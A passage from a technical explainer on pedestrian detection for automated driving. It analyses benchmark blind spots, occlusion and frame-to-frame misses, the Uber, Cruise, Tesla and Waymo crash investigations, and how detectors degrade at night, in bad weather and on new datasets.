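| Wrong class | A box surrounds the person but has a label such as "bicycle" | A miss for the class "person" |
| Wrong position | The box is loose, or the estimated distance is wrong | A match if the IoU is at least 0.5, whatever the error in distance |
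| Lost track | The boxes are there, but the software fails to link them into one moving person | A match in every frame |
| Hidden person | No sensor has a view of the person | Nothing to score |

A late detection is a temporary miss, and it is dangerous if the vehicle no longer has time to avoid the person. A detector's score doesn't count lost tracks, where the system stops following a person it had already detected, but the vehicle may then respond as if that person had just appeared. When a person is hidden from every sensor, the detector isn't at fault, and the vehicle can only allow for them by driving slowly enough to stop if someone steps out.

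### What the 50-pixel limit leaves out

With the 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a person 1.8 m tall appears 50 pixels tall, the minimum for the "reasonable" subset, at a distance of 36 m. A vehicle can stop within 36 m from 69 km/h on a dry road, or from 60 km/h on a wet one with braking at 5 m/s². At higher speeds, it must respond to people who are too far away to be included in the subset. For a child 1.1 m tall, the distance is 22 m, and the corresponding speeds are only 52 and 45 km/h.

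Piotr Dollár and colleagues, who designed the Caltech benchmark, used the same geometry. At 55 km/h, a person 80 pixels tall is about 1.5 seconds away and a person 30 pixels tall is about 4 seconds away. They concluded that the sizes in between matter most for driving, because there is too little time to warn a driver about people who appear larger, and people who appear smaller aren't yet urgent. The 50-pixel limit falls in the middle of that range. Detectors at the time did poorly on small and partly hidden people, so the limit seems to have been set to suit what they could do.

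CityPersons was recorded with a sharper camera, so the subset reaches out to more than 80 m and includes so many distant people that they dominate the score. It can still exclude people at close range, and Feifel and colleagues show a scene where it leaves out someone standing directly in front of the car.

### Sorting errors by what caused them

At a workshop in 2022, Feifel and colleagues proposed a finer division. They used labels for CityPersons images that identify the type of object each pixel belongs to and, for people, which individual. If a person's pixels fill less than 60 percent of their bounding box, the person is a candidate for one of three categories of occlusion. Environmental occlusion means objects such as cars or plants cover the person, or the edge of the image cuts them off. Crowd occlusion means other people cover them, and ambiguous occlusion is a mixture of the two.

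Everyone else is clearly visible and counts as foreground or background, depending on braking distance. The researchers assumed a speed of 30 km/h, a processing time of 0.4 s and a slippery road that allows braking at about 2.9 m/s². With 6 m added for a safety margin and the length of the car ahead of its rear axle, the total is 22 m. Clearly visible people at least 190 pixels tall, the height of an adult at that distance, count as foreground. Of the 2,549 people in the test images, 348 were in the foreground, 1,269 in the background and 932 in the three hidden categories.

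False alarms fall into three groups. A scale error is centred on a real person but has the wrong size, and a localization error overlaps a person without matching them. A ghost detection has no person near it. Feifel and colleagues regard ghost detections as the most disruptive, because the vehicle may respond to a person who isn't there.

They then trained 44 detectors, eleven from each of four network designs. All four designs predict people's positions directly, without anchors or a second stage, so none of the detectors was a Faster R-CNN. The table gives each design's log-average miss rate, averaged over its detectors. In the last column, only ghosts count as false alarms.

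| Network | "Reasonable" subset | Background | Foreground | Foreground, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 10.4% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 11.2% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 12.4% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

The usual benchmark score is almost the same as the background score, but the models rank differently in the foreground. FPN-ResNet-50, which uses a feature pyramid, is last on the "reasonable" subset but second on nearby people. Its second place is uncertain because the foreground differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. The model with the best benchmark score was also the best in the foreground, but the benchmark was a poor guide to how the other three ranked there.

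An average over nine false-alarm rates is also a poor guide to how a detector would perform at the setting a vehicle would use. The researchers therefore looked for the highest confidence threshold at which each detector missed as few foreground pedestrians as possible. Of the 44 detectors, 37 could find all 348 pedestrians. The other seven each missed one, even at a threshold of 0.01. At these thresholds, the detector with the fewest ghosts still produced 0.48 per image, or about five a second at ten frames a second.

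The foreground category only roughly indicates danger. It includes a woman waiting at a bus stop 10 m away, but a child half hidden behind a parked car 8 m ahead is categorized under environmental occlusion. A detector could therefore find everyone in the foreground and still miss the child. The category also depends heavily on speed. At 50 km/h, the same braking assumptions give a distance of 45 m, where an adult is only about 93 pixels tall, so many people in the background category would move to the foreground. Formal criticality measures are meant to account for this by including how each person and the vehicle are moving.

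### How long a miss lasts

The danger of a miss also depends on whether the detector finds the person in the following frames, which a test on single images can't measure. Suppose a detector misses a half-hidden man in 61 percent of frames, a rate similar to the scores for heavily hidden people on Caltech. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing him in ten frames in a row is 0.61¹⁰, or 0.7 percent. If the detector either finds him in all ten frames or misses him in all ten, the chance is 61 percent.

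A simple model covers the cases in between. Let s be the chance that the detector misses the man in one frame, given that it missed him in the previous frame. The chance of ten misses in a row is then 0.61 × s⁹:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Chance of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 61% (independent frames) | 0.7% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 95% | 38% |
| 100% | 61% |

A single detection in ten frames may not be enough, however. If the tracker needs three in a row before it starts a track, and each frame has an independent 39 percent chance of a detection, the chance that no three in a row occur among ten frames is 70 percent. When s is 90 percent, this chance falls to 45 percent, because detections then come in runs too. Correlation between frames makes a complete failure more likely but can also help a tracker to start. Engineers need to test the detector and tracker together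 on video to find out which effect is larger.

Misses are likely to occur in consecutive frames, because darkness, a dark coat or a parked car in front of someone's legs usually lasts for many frames. People who appear small in the image are a partial exception, because their detection scores can change as they move across the anchor grid.

A detector can miss a pedestrian for many frames in a row. In *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques*, Kohli and Chadha (2018) ran several detectors on dashboard video of a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road at night. In the video, which runs at 24 frames a second, the woman's feet appear at frame 60, her whole outline is visible by frame 73, and the car hits her at frame 95. Two single-stage detectors, YOLO and RetinaNet, first detected her at frame 74. A third, SSD, did not detect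 her until frame 90.

SSD therefore missed a fully visible person in about 17 frames in a row, or 0.7 seconds. If its miss rate were 61 percent and the frames were independent, the chance of 17 straight misses would be about 0.02 percent. Either the misses were linked or the detector's miss rate in this scene was far above 61 percent. Either way, an average over a dataset would have been a poor predictor of such a run. Brightening the video didn't help YOLO detect her earlier.

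This is weak evidence about misses in general because it comes from one clip that the researchers chose for its difficulty. The clip is also a poor record of the scene. When investigators from the NTSB, the US agency that examines serious transport accidents, visited the street at the same time of night, they could see considerably better than a similar recording suggested.

Using this video alone, even the faster detectors would have left little time to brake. Frame 74 is about 0.9 seconds before impact. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and hard braking, a car travelling at 69 km/h would still have hit her at about 59 km/h. But the Uber car also had lidar and radar, which had detected her much earlier.

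### Tempe, March 2018: an object with five seconds of changing labels

The car was a Volvo SUV with an experimental Uber driving system and a human operator behind the wheel. The woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m away. The car was travelling at 71 km/h and needed about 38 m to stop. The system's records show what happened next:

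| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
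| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, which left it no history from which to calculate her movement. It treated unknown objects as stationary, predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The woman was walking across the road throughout, but the software predicted that she would either stay still or move along the next lane. The car had to start braking about two seconds before impact to stop in time. At that point, the software classified her as a bicycle that would stay out of the car's path.

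A benchmark would count the woman as a miss for the whole 5.6 seconds, because the system never classified her as a pedestrian. That would be correct but would help little in explaining the cause, since the sensors kept detecting an object where she was. If the software had kept a continuous track of that object, even one labelled "unknown", it could have calculated that she was about to enter the car's lane.

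Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version from September 2018. This version classified the woman correctly 88 m away and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The result is encouraging, but it comes from Uber's own simulation. The new version also contained other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the history would have helped on its own.

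The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking, and to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. After that second, braking at the permitted 7 m/s² could no longer prevent the collision. The software was designed not to brake hard merely to reduce the impact speed, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from the moment it recognised the emergency, and the brakes had worked instantly, it would have hit her at just under 30 km/h.

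False alarms therefore contributed to the danger. Because of them, Uber didn't trust its system to brake hard without a check, and that check delayed braking even when the hazard was real.

Two other safeguards failed. The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with this braking active. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulations assumed perfectly working sensors, so the real result might have been worse. However, in a track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard car also avoided the collision or slowed substantially.

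The operator, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to detect the woman and respond. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier, and it rarely checked the video of them at work.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators in each car, Volvo's automatic braking switched on and no delay before emergency braking. It agreed to sell its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora, in 2020. The operator in the fatal crash pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

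### San Francisco, October 2023: a lost track and a person under the car

In the collision that led to the end of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, the vehicle had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from investigations that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent.

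The woman walked through a crosswalk against the signal, passed in front of the robotaxi and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but its software didn't account for collisions between other road users. Its tracking of her broke down 2.0 seconds before it hit her, and after that it classified her correctly only now and then. At 0.78 seconds before impact, she was about 6.6 m ahead in the robotaxi's lane, where the first collision had thrown her. The robotaxi sent commands to brake and steer 0.25 seconds before impact, because something was occupying the road, and hit her at 30 km/h.

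Accounts differ on whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Cruise wrote that the robotaxi "unavoidably struck her", and according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. Koopman points to another Exponent finding, that braking as she entered the lane would have avoided contact.

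The stopping formula supports Koopman's point, but the vehicle had little time. Braking from 30 km/h at 7 m/s² takes 4.8 m, which leaves less than 2 m, or about 0.2 seconds, for the vehicle to respond. With a reaction time of 0.5 s, it would have hit her at about 21 km/h. But the vehicle could have responded before she was in its lane. If it had started to do so within 1.8 seconds of the Nissan hitting her, it could have stopped comfortably short of her. To do that, its software would have had to brake for a person struck by a car in the next lane.

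The events after the impact fit the definition of a dangerous miss more closely. The front wheel ran over the woman, and she was trapped under the robotaxi. The vehicle's body blocked much of the lidar's view around her. A wide-angle camera on the left side recorded her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. The software also mistook the frontal impact for a side impact. After standing still for about a twentieth of a second, the robotaxi began to pull over and dragged her for 6 m at up to 12 km/h. It stopped because its wheels were slipping, not because it had recognised that someone was there.

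The safe response in this case was for the vehicle to stay where it was. Standard tests of pedestrian detectors don't cover this situation, because their "reasonable" subset leaves out people who are mostly hidden, such as someone whose legs alone are visible at the edge of an image. The software had tracked a pedestrian until just before a collision and then lost her. Koopman argues that this alone should have kept the vehicle still until a remote operator had checked, even without better detection.

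Cruise recalled and updated the software in November 2023, after California suspended its driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Tesla driver assistance in poor visibility

The vehicles in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes had several kinds of sensor. In October 2024, the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Tesla cars whose driver-assistance system relies on cameras. It had received reports of four crashes in which a car using the system entered an area with poor visibility from conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian.

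Glare and dust can affect several cameras at once, and every frame for several seconds. This makes a run of missed detections more likely, and a car without lidar or radar has no other type of sensor to make up for them. The same glare or dust may also keep the supervising driver from noticing a pedestrian in time. The investigation therefore also concerned whether the system can recognise poor visibility and respond to it.

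Opening an investigation doesn't establish that the system is defective or that a missed detection caused any of the four crashes. Establishing that a missed detection was the cause would require records like those from Tempe, which show separately what the sensors detected, how the software classified it and when the car began to brake.

### Waymo and children near schools in 2026

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she was crossing in the middle of a block in a school zone at about 8:30 a.m. The Washington Times (2026) reports that she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries.

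The detector does not appear to have missed her once she was in view. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) reports that the system detected her and braked hard before the impact, and that investigators found no evidence of speeding. Waymo said the car was traveling at about 17 mph (27 km/h) before braking and under 6 mph (10 km/h) at contact.

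On those figures, and with braking at 7 m/s², the car needed at most another half metre to stop. At its original speed, it covered that distance in about 0.07 seconds, less than the 0.1 seconds between frames at ten frames a second. The car may not yet be tracking a child who was hidden a moment earlier, so missing the child in even one frame can determine whether the car hits them.

A slightly lower speed would have had the same effect as earlier detection. The warning signs were all visible before the girl came into view. NHTSA (2026) lists school drop-off hours, other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency has opened an investigation into the collision. The NTSB described its March 2026 findings as preliminary and is still examining how automated vehicles anticipate sudden movements by pedestrians.

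A second US investigation of Waymo concerns children who may be hidden behind a school bus. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining 2,895 vehicles. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 and said all its vehicles had the correction by 17 November 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents reported to the regulator happened after that date, and NHTSA opened the new investigation on 6 November 2026 to determine whether the correction had worked.

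Children getting on or off a school bus may step out from behind it, where no sensor on an approaching vehicle can detect them. Stopping for the bus protects them even if the vehicle hasn't detected them. A robotaxi that drives past has to detect a child and brake in the distance left when the child appears. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, and the violations are not evidence that its vehicles failed to detect a pedestrian.

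## Detection in light, weather and places absent from the training data

A detector's error rate applies only to images like those used to measure it. Distribution shift means the conditions in use differ from those in the training data. For a camera on a vehicle, the main changes are in light (night, dusk, low sun), weather (rain, fog, snow), place (other streets, buildings and clothing) and camera (another lens, sensor or mounting position). Several often change together. If a detector was trained on images of dry afternoons in Germany, the light, weather and streets are all different on a wet winter evening in Oslo.

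### How new conditions lower a person's score

With two classes, person and background, Faster R-CNN's confidence score is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the network's raw output for "person" minus its raw output for "background". A man with z = 2 scores 0.88. If darkness weakens the edges of his outline and z falls to −0.5, he scores 0.38, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 discards his box. The region proposal network scores its anchors in much the same way, so darkness can also push the man's proposal out of the 300 that reach the second stage.

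Fog multiplies contrast by e^(−βd) at distance d, where β is larger in thicker fog. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains, which makes β about 3 divided by the visibility. In fog with 150 m visibility, a person 35 m away keeps half their contrast and a person 10 m away keeps 82 percent. Fog therefore impairs detection most for distant people, who already occupy few pixels.

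Raindrops on the windscreen blur parts of the image, and wet roads reflect lamps and figures. If these reflections score well as proposals, they can displace real people from the 300 that reach the classifier. Unfamiliar street furniture in a new city has a similar effect, because the classifier never learned to reject it.

Doubling a camera's focal length doubles a person's height in pixels, so anchors chosen for one camera may fit people badly in images from a new one. Cameras also process brightness and colour differently, and even one camera's images can be processed in more than one way. For the EuroCity Persons dataset, Braun and colleagues compressed 16-bit images to 8 bits with one setting for day and another for night.

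Differences in annotation rules between datasets can be mistaken for the effect of new conditions. CityPersons boxes are always 0.41 times as wide as they are tall, while EuroCity boxes fit tightly around the body. A person seen from the side with their legs together may have a tight box only 0.2 times as wide as it is tall. A detector trained on CityPersons would draw a wider box of the same height, giving an IoU of 0.2/0.41, or 0.49. This is just below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the benchmark would count both a miss and a false alarm even though the box surrounds the person.

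### Why a test set from the same source hides the problem

Researchers usually split one collection of images into training and test sets. Braun and colleagues cut each city's recording into chunks of at least 20 minutes and put 60 percent of each chunk into the training set, 10 percent into the validation set and 30 percent into the test set. They wanted a rain shower or an unusual type of road to appear in all three sets. They made the cuts where the car was moving so that the same person would rarely appear in both training and test images.

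Splitting one dataset into training and test images is a fair way to compare detectors, but the test images then come from the same cities and camera as the training images, and often from the same hour. The recordings also contain no heavy rain or snowfall, so scores on this test set don't measure how well a detector performs in either.

Datasets differ enough for people to tell them apart by eye. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), 78 people looked at pairs of images from four datasets and judged whether both images came from the same one. They were right 84 percent of the time. A network can learn the same differences and come to depend on them.

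An average miss rate can hide poor detection in difficult conditions, even when the test set includes them. Suppose 5 percent of the people in a test set appear at night and the rest by day, and the detector misses 40 percent of those at night but only 10 percent of those by day. The overall miss rate is 11.5 percent, only 1.5 percentage points above the daytime rate.

### Darkness: difficult or merely unfamiliar?

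A detector may do badly at night because dark images contain less information or because it was not trained on them. Braun and colleagues separated the two causes by training Faster R-CNN on equally large sets of day images, night images or a mixture. The table gives log-average miss rates for the "reasonable" subset, which in this dataset starts at 40 pixels.

| Training images | Tested by day | Tested at night |
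|---|---|---|
| Day | 14.5% | 33.4% |
| Night | 21.3% | 18.6% |
| Day and night | 14.6% | 23.1% |

The detector trained on daytime images was 18.9 points worse at night than by day. A detector trained on night images was only 4.1 points worse at night than the first detector was by day. Nearly four fifths of the loss therefore came from unfamiliarity with night scenes, which suitable training images can remove. A detector trained on a mixture of day and night images did less well at night than the one trained on night images alone, probably because the mixture contained fewer night images.

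Braun and colleagues trained a detector on all their night images, but its recall still fell for people closer than 8 m. They suggest that the car's own headlights caused this by creating very bright spots on people's legs. A miss at this range can matter in slow traffic, because a car travelling at 20 km/h can stop in 5 m. At 50 km/h, it covers most of the 8 m before its brakes start to slow it.

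### Five detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness

The five detectors that Mahin and colleagues compared had no training on bad weather or darkness. The researchers trained them on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American collection of driving scenes. They tested them first on 3,563 similar images and then on ACDC, a Swiss collection recorded in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table gives AP for people at an IoU of 0.5:

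| Detector | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 63.9% | 57.3% | 48.8% | 57.5% | 41.8% |
| YOLOv8m | 62.7% | 56.1% | 47.6% | 55.9% | 40.6% |
| YOLOv8n | 53.2% | 46.3% | 38.8% | 48.4% | 31.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 49.5% | 44.8% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 31.2% |
| DETR | 18.7% | 16.6% | 13.6% | 18.5% | 9.5% |

Night was the worst condition for all five, followed by rain. Faster R-CNN's recall for people was 59 percent on clear days, 53 percent in fog, 48 percent in rain, 56 percent in snow and 39 percent at night. The fog figure is uncertain by about 6 points either way because the fog images contain only 238 people.

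Mahin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Faster R-CNN is the most robust of the five. They base this on a Weather Robustness Index, the average mAP50 over the four ACDC conditions divided by the mAP50 on clear days. Faster R-CNN scores 0.80, YOLO11m 0.75 and DETR 0.69.

An index of this kind favours detectors with low starting scores. A detector that scored 10 percent in all weather would have a perfect index of 1. Of the two trained detectors, the index favours Faster R-CNN, even though YOLO11m had a higher AP for people in every condition. YOLO11m's score in rain was almost the same as Faster R-CNN's on a clear day.

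The index also gives cars, buses, trucks and people equal weight, although the fog images contain only 23 buses and the night images only 22 trucks. Much of Faster R-CNN's lead comes from trucks in rain, where it lost 2 percent of its clear-day AP and YOLO11m lost 21 percent. Calculated for people alone, the index is 0.82 for Faster R-CNN and 0.80 for YOLO11m. At night, YOLO11m lost slightly less of its AP for people (34.6 percent) than Faster R-CNN (36.9 percent). The researchers trained each detector once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

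Recall seems to favour Faster R-CNN, at 39 percent for people at night against 36 percent for YOLO11m. But the two detectors were running at very different levels of precision:

| Detector and condition | People found per 100 present | False alarms per 100 people present |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, clear day | 59 | 110 |
| YOLO11m, clear day | 55 | 18 |
| Faster R-CNN, night | 39 | 85 |
| YOLO11m, night | 36 | 13 |

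YOLO11m has a higher AP than Faster R-CNN, so it would probably find more people if its threshold were lowered until the two had the same precision. The comparison should rank the detectors by recall at equal precision or at an equal number of false alarms per image.

### What else changed between the two datasets

The drop from BDD100K to ACDC cannot be attributed to weather alone. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) recorded *ACDC* in Switzerland with a GoPro camera, so the streets and the camera changed along with the weather. They mounted the camera behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night. They also kept only the stretches with intense fog, rain or snow, which makes the test harder than one recorded on an average wet day.

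The results for trucks confirm that the datasets differ in more than weather. Faster R-CNN's AP for trucks rose from 48 percent on clear days to 61 percent in fog. Fog can't make a truck easier to detect, so the trucks in the Swiss images were probably larger or less hidden. The people may also have been easier or harder to detect for reasons other than fog, so the effect of fog on them could be larger or smaller than the 4.7-point drop suggests.

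Paired images in ACDC could reduce this problem. Sakaridis and colleagues drove each route again by day in clear weather and used GPS to match every bad-weather image to a clear one of the same place. Comparing results within these pairs would hold the streets constant, though not always the camera position. The rain result is also uncertain because Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rain images, while Sakaridis and colleagues describe only 1,000.

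The matched images also helped the annotators, who first labelled what they could identify in the bad-weather image alone, then used the clear image and the surrounding video to label regions that nobody could make out in a single frame. In any night-time test, annotators who have only the dark image may leave out the people who are hardest to see, and the detector isn't penalised for missing anyone without a label.

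The comparison between types of detector is even weaker. Mahin and colleagues trained all five with the same optimizer and learning rate, which suit some networks better than others. DETR's developers used a learning rate ten times lower. DETR's AP of 19 percent for people on clear days suggests that it was poorly trained here, so its low robustness index is weak evidence about how transformers perform in bad weather.

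### Whether the confidence score still means anything

A vehicle's software can use confidence scores sensibly only if they have a stable meaning. A detector is well calibrated if about 80 percent of its detections with a score near 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far it departs from this. Researchers sort the detections into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence c with the share a that are correct:

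ECE = Σ (n/N) × |a − c|

Here n is the number of detections in a bin and N is the total. Suppose a detector produces 100 boxes. Half have an average confidence of 0.9, and 80 percent of these are correct. The other half have an average confidence of 0.6, and 30 percent are correct. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.3, so the ECE is 0.2.

In the study by Mahin and colleagues, Faster R-CNN's expected calibration error was 0.20 on clear days, 0.24 in fog and snow, 0.26 at night and 0.28 in rain. Its confidence scores were unreliable in familiar conditions and even less reliable in all the new ones. A score threshold that engineers chose on clear days would therefore admit a different share of false alarms in rain. A tracker that treats a score of 0.9 as a 90 percent chance of a real person would also be wrong by a different amount in rain than on clear days.

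ECE is unsigned, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from excessive caution, but Faster R-CNN's low precision suggests overconfidence. The figures combine all four classes, and the rain images contain four times as many cars as people. In rain, the detector's precision fell from 48 to 26 percent for cars but only from 35 to 28 percent for people, so cars probably account for most of the rise in ECE.

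The three YOLO detectors had an ECE below 0.03 everywhere, and it was lower in bad weather than on clear days. However, many low-confidence boxes can keep the ECE this low even when the high-confidence boxes are poorly calibrated. For example, if a detector produces 900 boxes with a confidence of 0.01, none of them correct, and 100 boxes with an average confidence of 0.8, of which 60 are correct, its ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029. Yet the average confidence of the 100 boxes that a vehicle would act on is 20 percentage points too high. A useful comparison would apply the same minimum confidence to every detector and report the results for people separately.

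The calibration calculation leaves out missed pedestrians, because a person without a box isn't counted in any bin. A detector could miss nine people in ten and still be perfectly calibrated on the boxes it produces. Good calibration in the dark would therefore be no reason to assume that the road is empty when the detector finds no one.

### Rain at night

Rain and darkness do far more damage together than darkness does alone. Researchers who develop detectors for new conditions often use a benchmark with 19,395 clear daytime images for training and four separate test sets. Two recent papers include plain Faster R-CNN as a baseline: Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *FOUND*, and Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CD-FKD*. Their tables give these AP scores for people:

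| Test images | Wang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clear night | 37.4% | 43.6% |
| Fog by day | 33.2% | 35.1% |
| Rain at dusk | 23.4% | 24.2% |
| Rain at night | 11.6% | about 9% |

The last figure in the table is a correction of the 0.9 printed by Lee and colleagues, because their mean of 12.8 percent for all seven classes requires a value of about 9. On clear days, Faster R-CNN's mean over the seven classes was 48.1 percent in the first paper and 54.9 percent in the second.

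A detector would score an AP of roughly 12 percent if it found 12 of every 100 people with no false alarms and missed the other 88. A detector with this AP can find more people only if it also produces false alarms. Even the specially trained detectors that the two papers propose reach only 14.4 and 17.2 percent for people in rain at night.

Some caution is needed because, according to Wang and colleagues, some of the benchmark's rainy and foggy images are real photographs with the weather added by software. Artificial rain may lack the glare of headlights on a wet road, or contain patterns that never occur in real rain, and either could change the score. The two baselines also differ by 6 points on clear nights, where both papers list the same number of test images, so the version of Faster R-CNN and its training evidently affect the score too.

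### New regions and new cameras

Changing region within Europe affects detection much less than darkness does. Braun and colleagues compared seven cities in Germany and Switzerland with five further east, including Prague, Budapest and Zagreb. They matched the two groups for season, weather, time of day and density of people, and trained Faster R-CNN on 15,000 pedestrians from each region. On the western test images, the miss rate was 12.8 percent with western training and 14.5 percent with eastern training. On the eastern images, it was 9.2 percent with eastern training and 11.2 percent with western training.

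The comparison was repeated with 20 different divisions of the data, and statistical tests gave p-values of 0.0098 and 0.0020. The divisions reuse the same recordings, so these values probably overstate the certainty. But the local detector did better on average in both regions, which supports a real difference of about 2 points. All the recordings were made with the same camera on central European streets, so the result can't be used to predict what would happen in Lagos or Mumbai.

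The miss rate rises much more when the whole dataset changes. Braun and colleagues also trained Faster R-CNN on KITTI, an older collection of wide, low-resolution images from one German city. Its miss rate on CityPersons was then 57.7 percent, against 17.2 percent when it trained on CityPersons itself. The rate was 22.5 percent after training on EuroCity, which has far more people in its images and a camera similar to the one used for CityPersons.

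A detector's loss of accuracy between two datasets often depends on which one it was trained on. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) reports that YOLOv7 trained on KITTI detected pedestrians in BDD100K with an AP of 11.1 percent, 56 points below the result with BDD100K training. When trained on BDD100K, it reached 64.1 percent on KITTI. KITTI contains only dry daytime scenes, while BDD100K includes night, rain and snow, so the detector trained on BDD100K had already been exposed to much of the variety it needed.

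Chakraborty and colleagues found the same asymmetry with Faster R-CNN across all shared classes, using a stricter AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A detector trained on BDD100K scored 27.5 percent on Cityscapes, the source of CityPersons' images, compared with 40.2 percent for one trained on Cityscapes. A detector trained on Cityscapes scored 2.5 percent on BDD100K, compared with 29.8 percent for one trained on BDD100K. The paper's abstract and table labels support these directions, but its discussion reverses them.

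Some of that loss could come from datasets using different names for the same object. To test this, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced each predicted label with the closest one in the target dataset, using a model that compares word meanings. The score on BDD100K rose only from 2.5 to 4.0 percent, so naming was a minor cause, though a score this low could also reflect a problem in training.

### Does tuning for a benchmark make a detector fragile?

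The changes that made Faster R-CNN a good pedestrian detector in 2017 may have made it worse elsewhere. Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, trained detectors on CityPersons or Caltech and tested each on both. In this table of log-average miss rates, the arrow points from the training set to the test set:

| Detector | CityPersons → CityPersons | CityPersons → Caltech | Caltech → Caltech | Caltech → CityPersons |
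|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, unmodified | 24.1% | 17.6% | 12.2% | 52.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, tuned in 2017 | 15.4% | 21.1% | 8.7% | 46.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, newer network with feature pyramid | 16.4% | 11.8% | 9.7% | 40.8% |
| BGCNet, designed for pedestrians | 8.8% | 10.2% | 4.1% | 41.4% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 11.2% | 8.8% | 6.2% | 36.5% |

Hasan and colleagues argue that pedestrian detectors have become too specialised for their benchmarks and that general-purpose detectors cope better with new data. The first two rows support this for transfer from CityPersons to Caltech. Tuning lowered the miss rate on CityPersons by 8.7 points but raised it by 3.5 points when the detector was tested on Caltech. A plausible cause of the increase is that the anchor sizes were chosen from CityPersons, and people appear smaller in Caltech's images.

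In the other direction, the tuned version was better by 5.5 points, so tuning doesn't always make a detector more fragile. BGCNet, a specialised design, also beat the newer Faster R-CNN when trained on CityPersons and tested on Caltech, and almost matched it when the datasets were swapped. The strongest evidence for the argument is that Cascade R-CNN did worse than BGCNet when each was trained and tested on the same dataset, but better when they were trained on one dataset and tested on the other, in both directions. Both detectors used HRNet as their underlying network, so the choice of network can't explain the difference.

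All five detectors performed badly when trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons. Caltech has only 1,273 different people, all in one city, while the CityPersons training images have more than 19,000. None of the architectures in the table made up for such narrow training data.

Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Pedestrian Detection*, later extended the tests to a transformer called Swin, which replaced the convolutional network inside Cascade R-CNN. On CityPersons, the miss rate fell from 11.2 to 9.2 percent. But with training on Caltech and testing on CityPersons, it rose from 36.5 to 41.9 percent. They suggest this happened because transformers overfit more easily and researchers had spent less time tuning them. The second reason may no longer apply four years later.

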